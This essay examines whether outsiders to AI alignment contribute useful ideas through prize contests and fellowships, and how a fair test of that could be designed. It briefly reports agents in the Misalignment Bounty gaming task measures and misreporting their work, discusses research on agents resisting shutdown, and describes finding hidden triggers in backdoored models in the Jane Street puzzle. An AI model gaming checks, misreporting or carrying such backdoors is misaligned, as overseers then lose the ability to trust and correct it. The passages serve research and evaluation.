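Thornley has a partial answer, because he presents his method as a third line of defence. In his plan, developers first try to make agents do what people want, and then try to make them averse to resisting shutdown. His method is for cases where both fail. Its value therefore depends on how often both will fail, which his theorems can't establish.

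Thorstad's other objection is that neutrality can greatly reduce what an agent achieves. If an agent can collect one coin in a short life or 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent chooses the long life. A neutral agent chooses each life half the time and averages 50.5 coins. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because the measure compares it only with the best result for the lifespan it chose. The researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, so the scores near 1 in the table don't mean that making the agents safer barely reduced what they achieved.

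Thorstad isn't an entirely independent critic. He worked at the Global Priorities Institute from 2020 to 2023 (MINT Lab, *David Thorstad*), so he and Thornley come from the same small group of philosophers. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns records of AI agents' work into tests of how they respond to shutdown, cites three of Thornley's papers. This suggests some interest outside that group, but it doesn't show that anyone has adopted his method.

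### Paul de Font-Reaulx on human values

De Font-Reaulx, the other known philosopher among the winners of the AI Alignment Awards, received $5,000. He started from the problem that nobody can tell an AI what people want in every possible situation, so a very capable system would have to predict most of their preferences. People regularly predict one another's preferences about things that have never come up, even though human values may look too complicated for this.

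He thinks they can do this because values form a hierarchy, in which people value one thing because they believe it leads to another. Someone who knows that a student wants coffee to stay awake for an exam can guess that the student would accept strong tea, and would stop wanting coffee if the university cancelled the exam. A list showing only that the student prefers coffee to water wouldn't support either guess. De Font-Reaulx proposed that an AI should learn this structure, and sketched a theory of how people acquire it.

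Wentworth compared this structure to a Bayes net. The structure could help by reducing how many values must be specified separately. Twenty yes-or-no facts about the world can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and a flat list would need a separate value for each combination. If the facts matter only through their effects on three deeper aims, and those effects can be added together, 60 links and three weights are enough to work out all the values.

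Wentworth called this "an interesting and novel-to-me idea". He knew the contest's questions well, so his comment is direct evidence that a philosopher can tell an alignment researcher something new, even if the idea needed translating into technical language first.

A sceptic can cite the same comment. Wentworth found little technical development in the paper, and he supplied the comparison that made the idea precise. He also pointed out that Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist, had already worked on a similar way of representing values, so the idea was not new to computer science even though it was new to one alignment researcher. De Font-Reaulx himself wrote that he did not yet have a solution anyone could put into practice, and that some of his claims about human psychology could easily be false.

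Both readings are fair. The entry shows that an outsider can recognise something worth working on, but not that they can turn it into a method, which may take a technical partner. Thornley found technical co-authors, including machine learning researchers. A contest that judges 500-word entries from individuals gives outsiders little chance to meet such partners.

### The economists' argument from interest rates

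Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won a first prize of $50,000 in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest for *AGI and the EMH*. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know. The paper argued that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI, aligned or not, within 30 years.

Their argument uses a standard result in economics. People save less if they expect to be much richer later, and they also save less if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. A simple version of the relationship is:

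real interest rate ≈ impatience + (θ × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Here θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With invented figures of 1% for impatience, 1 for θ, 2% for growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if people come to expect 10% growth because of AI, or if they expect ordinary growth and an 8% yearly chance that AI kills everyone. Long-term rates in early 2023 were far below this, so either investors didn't expect such an AI or the market was badly wrong.

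Nearly all of this came from economics. The authors needed to know only that advanced AI might bring explosive growth or extinction, and could then apply their field's existing theory and data. It is less clear how far they were from the alignment community, since people who write about AGI for such a contest have probably followed the debate for some time.

The argument's strength depends on how much one trusts markets to predict an event with no precedent. If transformative AI arrives well before 2053, the argument may still have been right about what investors expected, but those expectations will have been a bad guide to when AI would arrive.

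A contest about forecasts suits outsiders because many disciplines have methods for estimating how likely something is, and entrants can use them without first learning how a model might deceive its trainers. At least two other winners relied on general methods. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events, and Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about each input affects the overall forecast.

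The judges could also reward an essay without accepting its conclusion. Schukraft writes that they sometimes liked an entry that argued clearly for a view they rejected, because the clarity made it easier for others to respond. By contrast, the Alignment Research Center gave at most an honourable mention to a training method that failed on counterexamples the Center had already listed.

But an essay on interest rates doesn't help anyone build an AI that does what its developers intend. The economists' success is good evidence that outsiders can improve estimates of when AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, but only weak evidence that they have ideas for alignment itself.

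### Do outsiders do better when organisers can run the entries?

Some contests reduce the need for expert opinion by asking for something the organisers can test on a computer. An early example is the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022, which asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers could run each task on models of several sizes and see whether performance fell. Entrants didn't need a theory of alignment. A psychologist, for example, could turn a common reasoning error into a set of test questions.

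Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a similar contest in August and September 2025. It asked the public for situations in which an AI agent does something its user didn't intend (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025, *Misalignment Bounty*). It received 295 submissions and rewarded nine, with one prize of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. In the winning examples, agents broke the rules of a task or gamed the measure of their work, and several then gave a misleading account of what they had done.

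Each entrant sent instructions and a self-contained computing environment. The organisers ran an agent in it, used a language model to search the records for misbehaviour, and examined all the examples themselves. This made it easy to confirm what the agent had done, but people still had to decide whether it mattered. The eight criteria included novelty, plausibility and "viral potential". Entrants could also refine a situation until the agent misbehaved, so Turtayev and colleagues distinguish the examples from misbehaviour that occurs unprompted.

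Unlike the organisers of the ELK prize and the AI Alignment Awards, Palisade published the submissions, but it didn't publish the entrants' professions. Two of the nine winning entries are in a folder for "selected participants", separate from the general submissions, so some of the winners may not have been strangers who answered an open call.

The 2026 puzzle from Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel came closest to having a single right answer. The organisers trained three language models to behave normally unless a prompt contained a hidden trigger, and entrants had to find the triggers. Kruger, who had years of experience in security operations, reported solving all three models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026). His background at first led him to expect a password or code, as in a hacking competition, and he spent considerable effort looking for one before he realised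 there wasn't any.

Even in this contest, entrants could mistake an interesting result for a correct one. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the organisers' explanation that one trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, and that some of the odd behaviour people had reported was unrelated to the intended triggers. The writer had found changes in the models' behaviour but none of the official answers.

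The puzzle also replaced jargon with hardware as a barrier to outsiders. Each model had 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. One entrant cracked some of the models by examining their internals, but thought an average user had no way to run anything so large (*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*). According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers provided online access and a much smaller practice model, so people without such hardware could still try.

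None of this shows that outsiders win more often when organisers can run the entries, because Kruger is one person and the backgrounds of most entrants are unknown. There are still good reasons to expect this format to help them. Entrants can test an idea before they submit it, so they depend less on knowing what experts have already rejected. Organisers can also judge an entry by its result, even if the entrant's vocabulary is unfamiliar.

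But the kind of problem probably matters more than the format. All three contests asked people to find something in an existing model, and the organisers could recognise it. The ELK prize asked for a method that works even where people can't check the answer, so a successful run on a computer wouldn't have settled whether an entry was right. Thornley's work falls in between. Anyone with the training can check his proofs, but Thorstad, who accepts them, still disagrees about what they mean for real systems. A contest for checkable entries would have rewarded the theorems and left that dispute open.

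### How many others tried?

Seven of the 118 entries to the AI Alignment Awards won prizes (about 6%), including the two philosophers' entries. The organisers haven't published how many entries came from philosophers, so we can't tell whether philosophers did better or worse than average. If they sent ten entries, 20% of them won, but if they sent 60, only about 3% did. The break-even point is about 34 entries, or about 51 if a third winning entry also came from a philosopher.

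The same is true of economists in the AI Worldviews Contest, which had 135 entries and six winners. We know about Thornley, de Font-Reaulx and the three economists because they won. A philosopher who spent the same four months working on a theorem without success would have left little trace. The Center for AI Safety can count such people more easily because it knows which philosophers it admitted as fellows and what each produced. But its fellows had all applied to work on AI safety, so we can't learn much from their record about philosophers who have never considered it.

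## What would a fairer test look like?

A fairer test would count everyone who tried, including the philosophers and economists whose entries won nothing. It would also compare outsiders with established alignment researchers on the same task. None of the open alignment prizes did either.

### A possible design

Suppose entrants in a contest had to propose ways to get an honest report from an AI system when nobody can check the answer. The organisers could deal with most of the known confounds, but doing so would have drawbacks.

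| What the organisers do | Confound it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Define "outsider" and "new" before anyone enters | Either side can reclassify a result it dislikes | Awkward cases fit neither definition |
| Recruit through other fields' own societies | Only people who already follow alignment hear about the contest | Months of outreach |
| Give insiders the same task and hours | A task that defeats everyone looks like a failure by outsiders | Alignment researchers lose time for their own work |
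| Have specialists restate the problem in each field's terms | People fail because of the vocabulary | Few people know both fields well |
| Pay for learning time | Only people who can work unpaid take part | Most of the budget |
| Judge blind, with a panel from several fields | Judges favour people they know or styles they are used to | More judges, who will disagree more |
| Score the ideas again two years later | Judges miss a good idea or praise an unsound one | A late answer |

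A fairer test could define an outsider as someone with a doctorate or five years' work in another field who has never had a job, grant or training place in machine learning or alignment. Elliott Thornley wouldn't qualify, because he held a paid AI safety fellowship in the months before his contest closed. The organisers could put people like him in a separate group for retrained entrants.

To define "new", the organisers could ask a dozen alignment researchers to write down every approach they know, then keep the list sealed until the judging ends. An idea would count as new if it appeared neither on the list nor in the published literature, so the judges would not have to rely on memory. They would still have to decide whether a new idea was important, so the organisers should set a rating scale and a pass mark in advance.

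Restating the problem for other fields takes work. An economist might be given a question about paying a witness whose testimony nobody can verify, and a biologist one about animals that gain by sending false signals. Both would also need a plain account of how developers train AI models. The UK AI Security Institute has tried something similar. *Our priority research areas* presents the institute's research agenda as "discipline-specific questions" and suggests that readers go straight to their own subject. But *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, the organiser's account of a five-week alignment programme, reports that writing guides for the different tracks took far more reading and mathematics than the team had expected, and delayed the start.

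Restating a question can also give away an answer or change the question. Before the contest opens, a few people from each field should read the version written for their field and explain the problem back to an alignment researcher.

Blind judging has a similar weakness, because entrants' vocabulary reveals their field. An editor could rewrite every entry in a common format, but might ruin an idea by misunderstanding it. The panel needs members from the entrants' own fields as well as from alignment. Without both, judges may be impressed by a payment scheme that any economist knows is flawed, or by one that ARC ruled out in 2021.

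The judges who score the ideas again after two years should be new and shouldn't know the earlier scores. They should check whether anyone has found flaws in each idea and whether it has proved useful. Counting citations would favour insiders, since researchers are more likely to follow up an idea from someone they know.

### How many entries would it need?

If important new ideas are rare, a contest needs a lot of entries to show that one group has them more often than another. Suppose 10% of entries from one group contain such an idea and 5% from the other do. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of detecting one that does. The number of entries needed from each group is then:

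n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.10 and 0.05, and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.842 to the 80% power. The two terms in the square brackets come to 0.730 and 0.312. The square of their sum is 1.086, and dividing that by 0.05², or 0.0025, gives about 435.

The contest would therefore need 870 entries, each from a different person. The ELK prize drew 197 proposals, and some people submitted more than one. Even if it had received one proposal each from 98 outsiders and 99 insiders, it would have had only about one chance in four of detecting the difference. The AI Alignment Prize, the ELK prize, the AI Alignment Awards and the AI Worldviews Contest together drew about 550 entries.

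Larger differences are much easier to detect:

| Rates of important new ideas in the two groups | Entries needed per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10% | 62 | 124 |
| 10% and 5% | 435 | 870 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,319 | 4,638 |

These figures hold only if judges recognise every important new idea. If they recognise only 80% of those in each group, the observed rates fall from 10% and 5% to 8% and 4%, and each group needs 553 entries instead of 435. Many applicants may also drop out. The five-week programme attracted 298 applicants, about half of them with PhDs, but only about 15 took part. The organiser blames the late and disorganised start, so a better-run contest should keep more of its applicants. If it lost them at the same rate, it would need about 8,600 sign-ups to get 435 outsiders.

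A contest the size of the ELK prize could test the more modest question of whether outsiders' poor understanding can be fixed by better teaching, as their defenders claim, or reflects a lack of ability, as Yudkowsky suspects. The organisers could randomly give each outsider either the original problem statement or a version in their own field's terms, then test everyone's understanding. If the clearer version raised the share who understood from 40% to 60%, about 97 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The test wouldn't settle whether outsiders have good ideas.

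### Programmes for people from other fields

Some funders already pay people from other disciplines to learn about alignment and work on it. The largest effort is the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. UK AISI chose research areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". Its call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed researchers who had never considered alignment.

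Applicants had six weeks to submit an outline. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the final versions. So a newcomer could get help from an expert who would not be judging the proposal.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. The coalition's total funding reached £27 million. One project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, applies the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of AI systems. They will study, for example, what happens when designers choose what an AI remembers and forgets.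 They can use their own field's methods, whereas an economist entering the ELK prize would have had to produce a training method that survives every counterexample.

The number of applications is close to the 870 that the fair contest would need, so recruiting on that scale is possible when the grants are large. They ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. But the announcement doesn't break down the applicants by discipline, and UK AISI also selected teams for their expertise and track record. One recipient, LawZero, was founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and is not an outsider to machine learning. UK AISI announced the grants in February 2026, so it is also too early to judge the research. It planned another round for that summer but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

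PIBBSS has a longer record. For its first summer fellowship, in 2022, it took 20 of 121 applicants, including about five philosophers, four brain or cognitive scientists, three biologists and two economists. Six fellows had almost no exposure to AI risk, and another ten had heard of it but hadn't encountered the technical arguments. The fellows joined a six-week reading group and then worked for 12 weeks on a stipend of $3,000 a month, most of them with an alignment researcher as mentor.

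The organisers judged that at least six to ten of the fellows made interesting progress. Projects on basic concepts such as agency went best, because philosophers and cognitive scientists already had much of the vocabulary. Projects that applied fields such as evolutionary biology to current machine learning had more trouble, and most of the successful ones came from fellows who already knew some machine learning. A sceptic can take this as a sign that outsiders have to learn the field before they are useful. The organisers partly blamed their own teaching, and planned to add lessons on machine learning and favour applicants who already knew some.

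The second fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Nora and Dusan (2024), in *Retrospective*, report that the typical fellow was now finishing a doctorate or past that stage, and that the research improved. One fellow, a law professor, wrote a paper on how liability rules could reduce catastrophic risk from AI, the kind of answer the ELK prize could not reward. But the organisers had more success with people from neuroscience and evolutionary theory than with those who study social systems. Open Philanthropy gave $239,000 towards that year's programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2023)*.

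After the third fellowship, in 2024, PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated their projects' outcomes at least seven out of ten. One mentor called some work on the internals of AI models "a 70th percentile paper" in that area. That estimate at least compares a fellow with insiders, though it is one person's impression of a project they probably wanted to succeed.

The third programme is the philosophy fellowship that Thornley held. Center for AI Safety (2023) reports that a dozen philosophers wrote 21 papers in seven months, and that a special issue they started at a journal received more than 30 submissions. At $60,000 each, the stipends alone would come to $720,000. Philosophers write papers wherever they work, so the number of papers mainly shows that they were willing to write about AI safety. The submissions are more informative because they suggest that philosophers outside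 the fellowship became interested too.

These programmes show that people from other fields will apply, that many can learn enough within a few months to start work, and that some produce research that specialists value. Without a comparison group, they can't show whether the same money and mentoring would have achieved more with machine learning graduates. They also choose their participants carefully, so their success rates don't apply to everyone in those fields.

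A fellowship could easily get a comparison group from its own applicants. PIBBSS interviewed about 40 people in 2022 for its 20 places. If it had drawn lots among the borderline candidates and followed both those it admitted and those it turned away for two years, it would have learned how much the programme contributed. To compare disciplines, it could have added some machine learning graduates and had everyone's final report scored by judges who didn't know each person's field. It would first need to be more open about how it chooses people. clem_acs, who led the 2024 fellowship, agreed with a critic that PIBBSS should publish its selection process for comment, and said PIBBSS didn't do this very well.

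### Is there a suitable question?

The contest also needs a question that people outside alignment can work on and whose answers judges can assess. A Rethink Priorities researcher who studied the idea of a very large alignment prize in 2022 thought the lack of such a question was the main obstacle. The researcher, a self-described junior generalist who spent about 16 hours on the study, was "mildly excited" about a prize, but only if the organisers ran it especially well.

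The study suggests three checks before anyone announces a prize. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept the prize question, a survey of the intended entrants should go well, and someone highly sceptical of such prizes should try to find fault with it. In 2022, alignment researchers didn't agree on which questions mattered most. The study cites an estimate that at most five people were seriously comparing the field's research agendas.

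The researcher also wanted entrants to know what they had to do to win, and thought "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work" was a poor standard. The study therefore favours engineering problems, where an answer either works or doesn't, and warns against an enormous prize for philosophy or theory. Choosing engineering problems would make the judging fairer, but it would leave out many of the disciplines whose contribution is in dispute. A contest to make a model resist tampering could show what security engineers can contribute, but it would reveal little about what lawyers or philosophers can.

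Another suggestion in the study was to run several contests, each aimed at a different group, such as mathematicians, philosophers or machine learning researchers. To be a fair test, each contest would need its own group of insiders, because the philosophers' success rate on one question can't be compared with the mathematicians' rate on another. Four contests, each comparing a 10% success rate with a 5% one, would take 3,480 entries in total.

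The researcher's rough cost estimates suggest how inefficient a huge prize can be. A moderately successful prize would attract about 175,000 hours of work, so a $1 billion prize would cost about $5,700 an hour and a $100 million prize about $570. The sponsor would pay only if someone solved the problem, but the researcher warned that failing to pay out could damage the reputation of a young field.

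Oscar Delaney, who posts as OscarD, made a new case for prizes in July 2026. He thought they were best suited to hardware for verifying how data centres use their chips, because a sponsor can specify in detail what it wants. For alignment, he considered a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only when a diverse panel was almost certain that someone had solved the problem, but he preferred to reward smaller steps towards a solution.

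Delaney acknowledged that people without savings can't work for months on the chance of a prize, and recommended combining prizes with money in advance. This supports paying entrants to learn. He also noted that competitors have a reason to keep early results and failures to themselves, and suggested smaller prizes for sharing them. In an experiment, though, the organisers should wait until the contest closes before publishing anything. Otherwise an insider might develop an outsider's idea, and nobody could tell which group had produced it.

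Replying to Delaney, a commenter called Austin said that people who like prizes underestimate "deal flow", the steady supply of good entrants. He thought organisers had to pursue promising people, make it easy for them to take part and give them quick feedback, and that this mattered more than a large sum. He considered a blog's book review contest very good at finding talent and was less impressed by Open Philanthropy's high-paying essay prizes. Another commenter replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

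If Austin is right, an advertisement in an economics society's newsletter won't be enough, and someone will have to call economists directly. That would make the economists who enter less typical of their profession. But the claim about outsiders mostly concerns experts with unusual knowledge, so testing the people a society's officers recommend might be better than testing whoever has a free month.

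### What does AI change?

In a contest held now, unlike the ELK prize, entrants could ask an AI model to explain the problem. A historian who doesn't know what a Bayes net is could get an explanation with as many examples as they need, and have the model turn a rough idea into a technical argument. This should reduce the insiders' head start, and it makes a lack of technical vocabulary a weaker excuse for a poor result.

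It also makes the result harder to interpret, because the idea in a biologist's entry may have come from the model. If everyone uses similar models, the two groups will also look more alike. Suppose that 10% of people in one group and 5% in the other would have an important new idea unaided, and that a model independently supplies one to 20% of entrants in both. Then 28% and 24% of entries would succeed. Detecting that difference takes about 1,890 entries per group, more than four times as many as without the model.

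The organisers could give the question to several AI models a few hundred times before the contest and add their answers to the sealed list. Ideas that the models produced unaided would then not count for either group. This wouldn't exclude an idea that came from a long conversation between a person and a model, but such an idea may well depend on what the person knew.

AI also increases the number of entries. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. For 2027, its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee introduced the rules, but STOC lists 1,665 submissions for that year.

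The STOC committee explained that AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them. STOC therefore limits each author to five papers, publishes all submissions and names the authors, who should be "willing to stand behind their work". It also requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which the authors explain the work, its context and what is new about it. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

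An alignment contest could borrow the requirement to explain. An outsider who can explain why an idea should work, and how it relates to something in their own field, has probably contributed more than one who can only read out a model's argument. But the video would reveal who the entrant is, so judges who saw it could not score blind. Judges could instead score the anonymous text first, and separate examiners could then interview the top-scoring entrants and a random sample of the rest. At half an hour each, 200 interviews would take 100 hours.

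NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, requires people who submit papers arguing for a position to write the text themselves. They may use AI in their research, but only for small changes to the text, such as copy-editing. In an alignment contest, this rule would help judges tell whose argument they were reading, but outsiders would again have difficulty writing in another field's language. Feige (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, would let researchers use any AI tools and require them to report how much the tools contributed. This would suit an experiment better, if people reported truthfully, because the organisers could compare entries with similar amounts of AI help.

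Rules meant to prevent a flood of entries can also exclude outsiders. ICLR, another machine learning conference, now allows a new author to submit only one paper unless a co-author is qualified to review for the conference. The organisers argue that AI lets people produce "paper-shaped objects" in areas they don't understand. They admit that the limit may restrict established interdisciplinary researchers who have published elsewhere.

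ICLR's figures for 2026 come close to a real comparison of newcomers with insiders. About 20% of submissions had no author qualified to review. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Reviewers didn't know who the authors were, so reputation is unlikely to explain much of the gap. But the newcomers included students, experts from other fields and people who submitted AI-generated text, and everyone chose their own topic. The organisers also called many of the newcomers' papers excellent.

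### Would the answer be worth the cost?

Paying 870 people for 60 hours each, at $50 an hour, would cost $2.6 million before any prizes. Judging would take another 2,610 hours if three judges each spent an hour on every entry, and the second round of scoring would add more. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The $2.6 million would be more than a fifth of that.

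The insiders' time might be the greater loss. At 60 hours each, 435 alignment researchers would give up 26,100 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work, largely to provide a comparison. Most prize organisers want ideas or recruits, and they can find both by reading each proposal and interviewing each candidate, without knowing how outsiders compare with insiders on average. UK AISI didn't need to know how good economists are at alignment in general before it funded Bergemann and Morris.

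This objection is convincing for a single prize that has to run the full experiment. It is weaker for a funder that spends tens of millions of dollars over several years, because that funder must decide where to advertise, whether to pay for training and which disciplines to include before it sees any proposals. If outsiders had important new ideas 30% of the time and insiders 10%, or the reverse, a pilot with 124 people could probably detect the difference. The fees would be $372,000, not much more than the $274,000 that ARC paid out in the ELK prize. If the pilot found no clear difference, the funder could reasonably decide not to spend another $2 million looking for a smaller difference.

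Organisers who only want ideas or recruits can still collect much of the missing evidence at little cost. They can use the entry form to ask about training, ties to the field, hours spent, understanding of the problem and use of AI, then publish the totals for all entrants. If several contests asked the same questions, researchers could combine the results and might eventually have data on a useful number of outsiders, without anyone paying for 870 entries at once.
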